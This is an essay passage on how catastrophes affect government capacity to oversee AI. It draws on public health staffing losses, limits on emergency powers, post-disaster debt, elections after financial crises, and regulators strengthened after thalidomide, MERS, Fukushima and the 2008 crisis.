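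The federal changes also affected state and local departments, which depend on federal money and advice. In March 2026, the de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) went back to people who had answered its 2024 survey, and 4,827 replied. Job satisfaction had hardly fallen, and one in four planned to leave within a year, about the same share as in 2024. But 22 per cent of those planning to leave cited job instability, up from 11 per cent. Among staff aged 61 or over, the share planning to retire within a year rose from 11 to 23 per cent, so the planned departures would remove a good deal of experience.

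The work seems to have suffered more than morale. In the same survey, 41 per cent said their unit's budget was worse than in 2024, 29 per cent said their agency had become less able to do its work, and 44 per cent said information from federal health agencies had become much worse. People who had already lost their jobs were unlikely to reply, so the survey probably understates the damage. Dismissals in a central agency can evidently weaken other offices that have dismissed nobody. The state offices that receive AI incident reports could be weakened in the same way if they came to rely on federal testers whose jobs were then cut.

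### The powers that legislatures took back

American officials entered the pandemic with strong legal powers, most of them held by the states. *Following the Science*, a study of the early response, reports that 42 of the 50 governors issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days. By the spring of 2021, legislatures were passing laws to limit such orders.

The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023) counts every state bill on emergency health powers between January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Legislators introduced 1,531 and enacted 191, about one in eight, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. Of these laws, 65 in 25 states limited emergency authority, and 17 in 12 states widened it. Another 30 stopped local governments from using particular measures, such as mask mandates, and 163 regulated how officials could use specific measures.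 Many laws fell into more than one group. Legislatures passed seven of the 191 over a governor's veto.

Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted only laws already in effect and found that 21 states had limited governors or state health officials. Fourteen of those states had also limited local officials. North Dakota required elected officials to approve some health orders, and Tennessee prohibited officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination.

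Kansas passed the first of these laws in 2021. It lets a county replace the governor's order with a weaker one of its own. No other state had done this by May 2022. The governor can still order masks or closures across the state during an outbreak, but that power may be of little use because any county can opt out, including the one where the disease is spreading fastest.

Utah restricted its state and local health officials more broadly than any other state did. It narrowed their ability to issue emergency orders, limited what the orders could cover and how long they could last, and allowed the legislature or another body to end them.

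Supporters of such laws had a serious argument that went beyond resentment of masks. A leader who can keep renewing an emergency can go on hiring and signing contracts with less scrutiny than usual. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* describes a bill in Puerto Rico that would have limited the governor's emergency powers and the length of states of emergency, regulated hiring and purchasing while they lasted, and tried to prevent corruption. Both chambers passed the bill in December 2021. Governor Pedro Pierluisi vetoed it the next month, arguing that existing law already provided a framework and questioning whether anyone can legislate for an emergency in advance.

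Many defenders of public health powers accept some checks. Moran-McCabe and Baumle think the new limits are dangerous, but they endorse the legal scholar Lindsay Wiley's principles, under which health orders would have time limits and officials could renew them. *Protecting the Public's Health in Pandemics* discusses a New York report that called for a law clearly defining emergency health powers in advance. With such a law, the state legislature might not have had to give the governor broad powers during the crisis. The dispute is therefore partly about who should be able to stop an order and how quickly.

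Nobody knows how much harm the limits will do. In 2022, Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no evaluation of the limits' effects, and described the evidence on the restricted measures, such as closures and mask mandates, as incomplete. Banning a measure with little benefit does little harm, but measures that did not work well against the last disease may work against the next one.

There is also no published count of the limits still in force. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Laws Addressing Public Health Authority to Respond to Emergencies* (2024) covers laws enacted between May 2022 and September 2024 and leaves earlier ones to a later update. A ban on requiring COVID-19 vaccines matters little once few officials want to require them. But a change to a state's general emergency law stays in force until a court or legislature undoes it, unless it has an expiry date. So powers lost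 in 2021 could well still be missing five or even fifteen years after the outbreak.

### Staff and powers for overseeing AI

AI testing bodies are much smaller than public health departments and compete with richer employers. Their model testers can often move to the companies whose models they have been testing. Even without a catastrophe, only 19 of the hundred or so technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute would remain after five years if they left at the same rate as American public health workers aged 35 or younger, about 29 per cent a year. A catastrophe would make staffing worse if it sped up departures or made replacements harder to find.

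Replacing staff would be the harder problem. American health departments could expand quickly in the pandemic partly because much of their work doesn't require rare skills. Leider and colleagues' 2022 count includes 37,576 office and administrative staff but only 2,045 public health physicians and other clinicians. Nearly everyone on an AI testing team is a specialist, and after an AI-made epidemic the companies would want the same people to check their own models. Emergency money would help a government compete for them, but if it paid for temporary contracts, as it did in public health, it might run out just before the fifth-year decision.

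Testers would probably face less risk of harassment than health officers, whose orders closed schools and businesses. The risk would be higher for the few people named on a refusal.

Legal powers differ more between public health and AI. A backlash can remove only powers that exist, and American AI officials have hardly any. Public health officials have more, as *Ending of the COVID-19 Related Public and National Health Emergency Declarations* shows. The federal health secretary can declare an emergency after consulting health officials, without waiting for a state to ask, and can then support investigations, sign contracts, bring in temporary staff and draw on an emergency fund. No American official has a similar power for an AI incident. After an AI-made epidemic, the health agencies would therefore get extra staff and money straight away, while the people investigating the model would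 have only their ordinary budget.

Congress would probably write emergency powers over AI during the emergency, as New York's legislature did with public health powers. Powers written in a hurry tend to be broad, and the companies and users affected would soon have reasons to want them cut back. About a year after officials used public health powers that had existed for generations, state legislatures began limiting them. New powers over AI would have no such history to protect them, so by the fifth year Congress could have created them and taken some of them away.

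## Do catastrophes leave governments too indebted or too divided to act?

An agency depends on a legislature to fund its staff and pass the laws that give it powers. A catastrophe could make both harder. People who have lost their jobs or customers pay less tax, just as the government has to spend more on relief and rebuilding. The government borrows the difference, and the interest then leaves less money for everything else. The next elections may also produce a parliament in which no one can form a majority.

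### What a disaster does to a budget

*How Do Governments Respond after Catastrophes?*, by the World Bank economists Melecky and Raddatz (2011), uses yearly figures for high- and middle-income countries from 1975 to 2008 to estimate how government spending, revenue and economic output changed after disasters. After floods, droughts, storms and other climatic disasters, governments spent about 15 per cent more and collected about 10 per cent less revenue. A government with a balanced budget of 100 would then spend 115, collect 90 and borrow 25.

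After other kinds of disaster, deficits did not rise on average, except in lower-middle-income countries, where they rose after every kind of disaster. Epidemics are grouped with famines, insect plagues, industrial accidents and transport accidents in a leftover category, so that category's average is a poor guide to a pandemic.

Countries that already had high debts did not suffer larger falls in output after disasters, and their debts did not seem to limit what they could spend. Melecky and Raddatz suspect that a large debt is often a sign that lenders trust the borrower. Access to credit mattered more. In countries with well-developed financial systems, governments raised spending by 55 per cent after disasters and output did not fall significantly, while countries with weaker financial systems lost 2 to 10 per cent of GDP. Widespread insurance also reduced the economic damage without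 large deficits.

Governments that cannot or will not borrow more after a disaster have to shift money from other uses. *The macro-fiscal aftermath of weather-related disasters*, which covers 19 developing Asian countries between 1970 and 2015, reports that budget totals stayed surprisingly stable after severe disasters, sometimes by choice and sometimes by necessity. Some governments paid for the response by cutting other spending. This probably threatens a small regulator more than a deficit would, because the money for rebuilding has to come from existing budgets. But *The Fiscal Shocks of Natural Disasters* (2026), a meta-analysis, calls the evidence "fragmented and inconclusive".

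Debt is easier to carry if the economy recovers. In *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2013) compared each country hit by a large disaster with a weighted mix of other countries, chosen to estimate how it would have fared without the disaster. Only extremely large disasters lowered output for long, and that result came from two cases, Nicaragua after its 1972 earthquake and Iran after its 1978 one. Both countries went through revolutions in 1979. After they accounted for the revolutions, even the largest disasters had no significant effect on growth.

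This is reassuring only if the revolutions would have happened anyway. Many Nicaraguans turned against the ruling Somoza family partly because it stole relief aid after the earthquake. If the disaster helped cause the revolution, then controlling for the revolution leaves out some of the harm the disaster did. Two cases are too few to settle this, but in both, the lasting economic damage came with political upheaval.

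### Debt since 2019

COVID-19 shows how long debt from a worldwide shock can last. In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published these figures for government debt as a percentage of GDP.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 82.1 | 97.4 | 89.2 | 95.3 |
| United States | 108.8 | 132.6 | 119.1 | 125.8 |
| United Kingdom | 84.9 | 104.8 | 97.5 | 103.6 |
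| Euro area | 83.3 | 96.1 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| China | 59.8 | 70.1 | 77.3 | 106.9 |

World public debt rose by 15 percentage points of GDP in 2020, fell for two years and then started to rise again. The pandemic is only one cause. Governments have also faced an energy crisis in 2022, trade disruptions and a war in the Middle East, and most of China's increase came after 2020. The United States was already running a deficit of 5.8 per cent of GDP in 2019. Spain's debt, by contrast, peaked at 119.2 per cent of GDP and should fall to 98.2 per cent in 2026, close to its 2019 level. A country can therefore work off the debt from a catastrophe in about six years, but in 2025 more than two thirds of the 175 economies covered by the IMF's *Debt is higher and rising faster in 80 percent of global economy* (2025) still had heavier debts than before COVID-19.

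The debt is also becoming more expensive. In *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) project that US interest payments will rise from about 2.8 per cent of GDP before the pandemic to 5.7 per cent in 2031, roughly what the country will spend on Social Security, its public pension system. They attribute part of the upward pressure on interest rates to the growth that investors expect from AI. Valdes, who runs the IMF's fiscal department, said in October that most countries were considering spending more, not less, according to AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026). A catastrophe in the next few years would therefore hit governments still carrying much of the cost of the last one.

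### Unable to pay, or unwilling

An AI regulator costs so little that debt is very unlikely to stop a rich country from having one. If Congress gave CAISI the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, ten times its present appropriation, and borrowed all of it for ten years, the total would be $1 billion. That would add about 0.003 per cent of GDP to a debt of 125.8 per cent, too little for lenders to notice.

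Inability to pay is a problem in poorer countries. According to AsiaOne, interest takes more than 15 per cent of tax revenue in low-income countries, up from about 9 per cent between 2011 and 2019. But frontier AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, and neither country is close to having to give up forty model testers to pay its creditors.

In a rich country, debt could weaken AI oversight only by making politicians less willing to pay for it. One way this could happen is through across-the-board cuts. In 2011, after the financial crisis had pushed up US debt, Congress ended a fight over the government's borrowing limit by agreeing to automatic cuts. In March 2013, these took about 5 per cent from most domestic agencies, regardless of what each one cost or did. A hiring freeze is similarly indiscriminate. It saves almost nothing at an office of forty people, but it prevents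 the office from replacing any specialist who leaves.

Politicians can also use debt to justify cuts they want to make anyway. The US health department expected its 10,000 layoffs in 2025 to save $1.8 billion a year, which is about 0.1% of that year's federal deficit and too little to noticeably reduce the debt.

Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the most informative tests may be much more expensive, and the objection would weaken if so. Even then, the cost would be small next to a national budget. Debt is a less likely explanation when a government cuts its regulator while raising other spending. The United States is expected to run a deficit of 7.5 per cent of GDP in 2026, so it is borrowing freely for other purposes. CAISI's $10 million is a political choice that Congress made without a catastrophe forcing it. A catastrophe could change that choice in either direction, depending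 partly on who wins the elections that follow.

### Elections after financial crises

The best long-run evidence on elections after a shock concerns financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) matched 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014 with 103 banking crises. Far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. Controlling for growth and inflation reduced the gain to about 30 per cent, which would take a party from 6 to about 8 per cent of the vote. These figures begin in 1919, because the sources on earlier parties were too poor to classify them. The far left made no comparable gain.

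The number of parties in a parliament and the size of the governing majority probably matter more for AI rules than a larger far-right vote, which doesn't by itself make a parliament hostile to them. After crises since 1950, governing parties' share of the vote was 4.4 percentage points below its usual average of about 50%, so many governments would have lost their majorities. On average, more than one additional party entered parliament. Weaker governments were also less stable, and changes of leader were more likely. None of this weakening was visible before the Second World War. In the United States, the weakening would have to take a different form, because Congress has only two sizable parties, which can move apart without a third one appearing.

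The effects fade within a decade. Governing parties' loss of votes was largest in the second year, at about 9 per cent of their previous share, and by the fifth year it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The far right's gains peaked around the fifth year and were indistinguishable from zero after the eighth. The extra parties took the full ten years to disappear. If an AI catastrophe followed the same course, the government would be weakest while trying to write a new AI law, and parliament would still be fragmented when the company in the hypothetical case applied for permission in the fifth year.

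### Blame or loss

Funke and colleagues also looked at ordinary recessions and at deep recessions without a banking crisis, in which output fell by more than in the average financial crisis. This table gives their estimates, for the period since 1950, of how much each measure had changed four years after a recession began.

| | Recession with a financial crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep recession without a financial crisis |
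|---|---|---|---|
| Governing parties' vote share | −4% | 0% | +3% |
| Far-right vote share | +28% | +7% | +5% |
| Street protests, relative to trend | +29% | 0% | +4% |
| Fragmentation of parliament | +1.4% | +0.5% | +2.6% |

In the last two columns, only the 3 per cent gain for governing parties is statistically distinguishable from zero. People lost at least as much income in deep recessions as in financial crises, yet they seem to have rallied behind their governments in the recessions and turned on them after the crises. Lost income alone therefore cannot explain the political damage.

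The economists offer three possible reasons but test none of them. First, voters may excuse a recession that began with an oil shock, a war or a natural disaster, but blame a banking crisis on bad policy and favouritism. Second, governments usually rescue banks, and voters hate bailouts. Third, financial crises may cause uglier fights between creditors and debtors, or increase inequality more.

The contrast is also less certain than it looks in the table. In the fifth year, the estimated far-right gain after deep recessions jumps to 29 per cent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include both zero and the gain after financial crises. Between the world wars, the far right gained after every type of recession. Blame probably matters more than loss in the first few years, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

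The cause of a disaster also doesn't determine whether voters excuse it. COVID-19 was a disease, yet Americans split along party lines over their health agencies because politicians gave them people to blame. An AI-made epidemic would be harder to excuse because private companies would have taken risks for profit, somebody in government would probably have had a warning, and voters could reasonably think the deaths had been avoidable. If the economy depended on the AI companies and the government protected them from ruin after the attack, that rescue would resemble the bank bailouts.

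### Weaker governments and stalled reform

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, studied a wider group of up to 70 countries and found the same weakening of governments. After a banking crisis, the governing coalition's share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56 per cent, and the opposition's rose by 8. These figures cover whichever government was in office, so they reflect weak replacement governments as well as voters removing those in charge when the banks failed. In surveys covering about 250,000 people in 60 countries, the share who placed themselves in the political centre fell after three of the four kinds of crisis studied (banking, currency, inflation and government debt).

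They expected weak governments to pass fewer reforms, but their evidence for this is much thinner. They used an IMF database that scores seven areas of financial policy, such as bank supervision and barriers to new banks, by how liberal the rules are. Reforms became more common after crises, but they were small. On a combined 21-point scale, where a change of 3 counts as a large reform, the average change ranged from a fall of 0.13 after banking crises to a rise of 0.78 after currency crises. Some policies became less liberal after banking crises, as governments raised barriers to new banks and took more banks into state ownership.

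The evidence that weak governments stall reform is weaker still. In the years after a crisis, governments with fewer votes tended to pass fewer large reforms, but the economists warn that their analysis may not account for other things that changed at the same time. They also could not rule out a sizeable increase in reform after some kinds of crisis, and they call the evidence for gridlock "less clear-cut" than the evidence for polarization. The US Congress passed a major financial reform in 2010, when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency.

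They conjecture that a group needs to be better organised to get anything done in a polarized legislature, which favours large banks over scattered mortgage holders. If they are right, polarization would also favour AI companies after a disaster, because the companies would already be organised while the victims' families would have to find each other.

### What deadlock would do to AI rules

Nobody has observed a legislature dealing with AI rules after a catastrophe, so applying the findings on financial crises to AI is inference. But the individual problems have all happened in the United States.

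A divided legislature may fail to renew a law that it broadly supports. From 2007, the government could inspect chemical plants that terrorists might attack and require them to improve their security. That power expired in July 2023 because one senator objected to a quick vote on extending it, although the House had just voted 409 to 1 for the extension. The House bill on CAISI would authorize its funding only through 2032. If an attack happened in 2027, the fifth-year decision would fall just as that authorization was running out. Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorization has expired, so CAISI could survive a missed renewal, but a regulator could not use an expired power to inspect a company or block a release.

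Opponents of an agency can also block the appointment of a director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in response to the financial crisis, opened in July 2011 without a confirmed director. Republican senators had said they would block any nominee until Congress weakened the post, and the Senate did not confirm one until July 2013. CAISI's director does not need Senate approval, so this problem would arise only if Congress turned the centre into a licensing agency with a Senate-confirmed head. Many people would want such an agency after a disaster.

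When Congress cannot pass laws, presidents govern by executive order, which the next president can cancel. In October 2023, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Any five-year period includes at least one presidential election, so an order issued in the first year after an attack might well be gone by the fifth. Some companies would delay complying until they saw who won the next election.

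Deadlock protects existing laws as well as blocking new ones. A Congress that cannot agree on a licensing law probably cannot agree to override California's and New York's reporting laws either. Division would therefore do the most harm where oversight still depends on passing new laws, as it does at the U.S. federal level.

AI oversight is not yet a party issue in Congress. The committee vote on CAISI was unanimous, and Cantwell and Rounds wrote their letter together. That agreement may not survive an attack. In 2019 most voters in both parties approved of the CDC, but their views split during the pandemic.

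## When has a catastrophe left regulators stronger?

Governing parties lost votes because of the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis also led Congress to pass its largest banking law in decades. A shock can evidently weaken politicians while strengthening regulators. Scholars of war, government growth and disasters have each tried to explain how.

### Wars, ratchets and focusing events

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) argued that making war and making states depended on each other. European rulers needed money to fight, so they built offices to collect taxes and forces to keep order, and these remained after the fighting stopped. He admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", but later researchers supplied some. *War Did Make States* (2023) confirms that warfare did much to expand the territory of European states, both before and after the French Revolution.

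A state that gains territory is not necessarily more competent, though. Conquerors also absorbed many of the losing states, so looking only at the survivors makes war seem better for states than it was. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* argues that today's wars have contradictory effects because winners and losers both survive them. Defeated states have been hard to rebuild, and have been rebuilt only when they faced a new outside threat. *Tilly Tally* (Taylor and Botea 2008) compares Afghanistan and Vietnam, which both fought for decades, though only Vietnam came out with a strong state.

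The economic historian Robert Higgs used the ratchet effect to explain the growth of American government. In a war or a depression people want the government to act, so it raises taxes, hires staff and takes new powers. Some of this outlasts the crisis because it has become part of statutes, court rulings and administrative habits. For example, Econlib's *Government Growth* traces New York City's rent controls to the Second World War. Hall and Yonk (2025) point out in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* that Higgs also gave weight to ideology, since a crisis changes what people think government is for.

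The evidence for the ratchet is mixed. *Crises and government* (2018) reports that governments were larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten. A ratchet alone would produce a peak and then a partial retreat, so something else may have driven the growth. Econlib quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world.

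In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied a shorter process. It begins with what he calls a focusing event, a sudden calamity that draws citizens' and officials' attention to a neglected problem. The event reveals a harm, mobilises people who want action, and makes new policy possible for a time. How much attention it gets depends on news coverage, on deaths and damage, and on how widely the harm spreads. Even if the attention leads to a new law, which isn't guaranteed, the law may not produce a capable agency.

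Higgs measured government by its size, scope and power, but a state can grow on all three while getting worse at a particular job. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States created a large Department of Homeland Security and moved FEMA into it. Hurricane Katrina struck four years after the attacks. A 2008 article summarised on Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* page concluded that the national focus on terrorism had eroded the capacity to manage disasters, and that this erosion mattered more than the division of powers between Washington and the states. It is therefore useful to ask how a strengthened regulator performed the next time it had to act.

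### Drug law after thalidomide

The FDA estimates that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries whose mothers took it while pregnant. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, doubted its safety and kept refusing to approve it in the United States. But about 20,000 American patients still took it, in what Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated trial. The 1938 drug law was also weak, since a company had to show only that a drug was safe and could start selling it if the FDA had not acted within 60 days.

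News reports of Kelsey's refusal appeared on 15 July 1962, and President Kennedy signed the new law on 10 October, 87 days later. Congress could move that fast because it already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and, according to RAPS, the association of regulatory professionals, he saw an opportunity.

The law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for approval before selling it. It gave the FDA 180 days to decide, along with the power to set manufacturing standards and control prescription-drug advertising, and it provided for regular factory inspections. The FDA also had to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

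That review was the first real test of the new powers. Contractors retested the old drugs through the 1960s, according to Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024). By 1984 the agency had ruled about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. This shows that it could use its powers against established companies, though it took nearly two decades. Its later record is more mixed. In 1995 it approved the opioid OxyContin with a label suggesting that slow absorption made abuse less likely. The economist Sam Peltzman also criticized the 1962 law, arguing in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better.

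The law also does not account for the growth in the agency's staff. The 1938 act, too, had followed a disaster, a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937, and it greatly increased the agency's duties. Yet in the early 1950s, some fifteen years later, the FDA's money and staff were still at about their 1938 level. A citizens' committee appointed in 1954 recommended increasing the agency's funding three- to fourfold over five to ten years, and Congress took notice. The push for more staff therefore began before the second disaster.

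### South Korea after MERS

South Korea founded its disease control agency in 2004, after the SARS epidemic (Chu 2025, *Effect of the establishment of the Korea Centers for Disease Control*). In 2015 a traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which spread mainly inside hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. State auditors found that officials had started their investigation late, even though the patient had come forward, and had ended it too early (*Infectious disease-related laws*). Hospitals had no approved test kits. *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19* reports that the failures and the government's poor communication weakened public trust in its handling of infections. The agency also lost expertise because many of the government's physicians resigned during the outbreak (Choi, *Disease Control Headquarters Expands, Secures Experts as Priority*).

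The outbreak therefore caused the same losses of trust and staff that the argument about AI oversight predicts, but the agency still became stronger. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) lists what the legislature added. The health ministry got up to 30 field investigators, and local governments got their own. Officials gained a legal basis for setting up an emergency operations centre, publishing where patients had been, and compelling people to be tested. Hospitals that treated infectious patients could claim compensation. The experts who categorised these laws had helped make policy during both outbreaks, so this is an insider's account, but the laws are public.

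South Korea's government also created a fast procedure for approving test kits in an emergency. It practised during the Zika alarm of 2016, when getting private laboratories testing took about 60 days. In 2020 the same steps took 10 days. The country found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January, and 47 medical institutions had begun testing alongside the government's laboratories by 7 February. By late March it had run more than 300,000 tests, over 40 times as many per person as the United States, according to Our World in Data's *Emerging COVID-19 success story*. About a year into the pandemic, The Wire Science reported 2.67 deaths per 100,000 people in South Korea and 129.43 in the United States.

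The gap in death rates narrowed later. Shin and Ki count 30,605 South Korean deaths up to 2023, or about 59 per 100,000, while the American rate was by then well above 300. Much of the difference may have nothing to do with MERS. South Korea's only land border is closed, most of its people live in cities, and early infections came in clusters that investigators could trace. It also had 12.3 hospital beds per 1,000 people, more than twice the average for rich countries. The improvement in its testing, from 60 days to 10, is better evidence of learning than any comparison with America.

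The reforms also fell short of what their supporters wanted. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 in South Korea* criticized the government for not building the planned infectious-disease hospitals and for keeping the agency under the health ministry. The agency became independent only in September 2020, when its staff rose from 907 to 1,476. Of the 569 extra posts, 384 were new and the rest were transfers. The agency had already performed very well in the first months, before these changes, so its success came more from procedures, legal powers and practice than from headcount.

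### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Official and private inquiries blamed complacency and collusion between regulators and the industry, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had criticised Japan's inspections in 2007 and the government had done nothing about it, according to a Japanese regulator cited in the Associated Press' *IAEA* (2016).

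Japan abolished the old regulator and in September 2012 opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) under the environment ministry. The NRA started with 500 staff and a budget of ¥50 billion a year (about $600 million at the time), according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*. That budget was about sixty times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Stricter safety standards followed in July 2013.

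Japan's new nuclear regulator became independent faster than it became skilled. When the IAEA returned in January 2016, it praised the authority's independence and openness but asked it to strengthen its technical competence (IAEA, 2016). Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reported that 150 Japanese inspection staff had taken a two-week course, while the 1,000 American inspectors had two years of training. Japanese rules also stopped inspectors from moving freely around a plant. By January 2020 they could make unannounced inspections at any time, though the IAEA's team leader still wanted the authority to talk more with the industry to get safety information earlier (The Japan Times, 2020).

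The NRA has been tested since by owners who wanted to restart reactors, though not by another accident. Japan shut down all its reactors after the accident, and by late 2019 only 8 of the original 48 gigawatts of capacity were running. Koppenborg, in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, concludes that the NRA resisted capture by the industry and raised the cost of nuclear power. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, the first refusal under the 2013 standards, according to ABC News. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024) explains that the standards forbid a reactor building above an active fault, and that a panel of experts had found such a fault in May 2013 and again in March 2015. The formal refusal came eleven years after the first finding, but the delay endangered nobody, because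 a Japanese reactor stays off until the NRA approves it. An American AI developer can release a model unless somebody stops it, so a slow regulator would be much more dangerous in the United States.

An inquiry published by the International House of Japan (2026) criticizes the strict system, comparing it to a teacher setting homework because operators spend their resources on meeting the regulator's demands and lose any incentive to improve safety beyond them. A campaign group has the opposite concern. In CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), it doubts that the authority is still independent of the operators.

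The old regulator's failure had cost it the public's trust, which the NRA set out to win back. It is difficult to say whether it has, because the national survey run since 2006 mostly covers nuclear power, not the regulator. In *原子力に関する世論調査* (2025), the survey report by the nuclear information body JAERO, 13.2 per cent of 1,200 respondents associated nuclear power with the word "untrustworthy" in October 2024, about the level before the accident. But a third had no view on its future, up from a fifth in 2014, and a third of those said they did not know which information to believe. More people thought the public had not accepted the restarts than thought it had. In Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025), 44.7 per cent favoured restarts and 26.1 per cent opposed them.

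Japan therefore built an independent regulator while much of the public distrusted the whole nuclear industry. That distrust probably helped the NRA refuse to let reactors reopen, because people who fear reactors need to trust an official who says one is safe to open, but not one who keeps it closed. After an AI-made epidemic, a regulator might similarly find refusals easy to defend and approvals hard, at least until voters started to miss what the refused systems could do for them.

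### Bank supervision after 2008

Supervisors had allowed American banks to enter the 2008 crisis with too little capital to absorb their losses. One supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had overseen Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the office, created a consumer protection bureau and required large banks to pass yearly stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Econlib treats the act as a ratchet like those Higgs described.

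The stronger system has faced two tests. In March 2020 the large banks had far more capital than in 2007 and none of them failed, but the government was also supporting households, businesses and markets with trillions of dollars, so the banks never faced the full shock. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. According to the Federal Reserve's review that April, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks, but had not forced it to fix the problems.

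Oversight had weakened by then. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which the strictest rules automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which was above the roughly $209 billion Silicon Valley Bank had at the end of 2022. The review also found that the Fed's supervisory staff fell by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022 while the banks' assets grew by 37 per cent. Michael Barr, who wrote it, was in charge of supervision and favoured tighter rules, so he had a reason to stress the loosening. Even allowing for that, the supervisors had seen the problem and did not act on it in time.

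### Conditions for strengthening

These cases suggest five conditions under which a disaster makes a regulator stronger.

| | US drug law | South Korea | Japan | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the state itself | None | Some physicians resigned | Little outside the region | None |
| Where the blame went | Drug makers and a weak law | The agency, which the state then upgraded | An agency the state then abolished | Banks, and an agency Congress abolished |
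| Plan ready beforehand | Kefauver's bill | In part | IAEA advice from 2007 | In part |
| Rich supporters of the rules | Some in the industry | Test-kit makers, later | Utilities that needed approval to restart | Few that lasted |
| Years until the next test | About 4 | 5 | 13, to the first refusal | 12 and 15 |

The clearest condition shared by all four cases is that the state was undamaged. MERS killed 38 people, and thalidomide did nearly all its harm abroad. Ministries, tax offices and universities kept working, so reformers had specialists to hire and money to pay them. Haiti had neither after the 2010 earthquake. The hypothetical AI-made epidemic would fall between Haiti and the four cases, and in the richest countries it would probably be closer to the four. If this condition matters, regulators in the worst-hit countries should gain the least from the same disaster.

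Blame is harder to classify. Japan and the United States could abolish an agency and give its work to another. In Korea the agency took the blame, but the government raised the rank of the agency's head. The CDC took the blame for COVID-19 without getting a fresh start, and politicians attacked it for years. Settling early who was at fault may matter more than renaming the agency, because people can then argue about what to build. It also helps if people see the state do something useful, as they did in the Guinean district where trust rose after Ebola. An AI testing office is small enough to replace in a week, but replacing it would gain nothing if its testers left.

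A ready plan explains the speed of the 1962 law better than public anger does. Comparing the dates of bills with the dates of disasters should test this. If reformers usually draft their plans in response to the disaster, the condition that a plan must already exist is wrong. For AI, bills already in Congress could serve the same purpose as Kefauver's, but a plan written before an attack might address the wrong danger. The law on chemical plants, for example, would have done little against a cyberattack.

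There is less evidence that rich supporters help keep a regulator strong. An industry lawyer drafted the 1950s recommendation to multiply the FDA's budget, which suggests that some companies wanted a capable regulator. Japanese utilities needed the NRA's approval before they could earn money from idle reactors. Bank supervision had no such supporters once the crisis faded, and mid-sized banks lobbied successfully for the 2018 law. Emergency money for American public health also lacked such supporters, and it ran out. AI developers might support a testing body if hospitals, insurers or banks refused to buy models without its approval.

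Vigilance fades with time, but a new agency needs time to develop. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* describes how vigilance fades between outbreaks, and suggests that Korea acted early in 2020 partly because MERS was still a painful memory. American banks had fifteen years to forget. But if the next test comes too early, a new agency is not ready for it. The hypothetical AI company applies for permission in the fifth year after the attack, so Korea and Japan can be compared in the fifth year after their own disasters. Korea's agency, which was already eleven years old when MERS struck, passed its test. Japan's agency was new, with strong powers but inspectors who had been trained for two weeks. An AI regulator created after an attack would be more like Japan's.

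### Disasters that changed little

All four cases are well known because regulation changed afterward. People have written histories of the thalidomide law but hardly any about hurricanes that led to no new law. A fair estimate of how often disasters strengthen regulators would start with a list of disasters above a certain size and record what happened to the responsible agency after each one, even if nothing changed.

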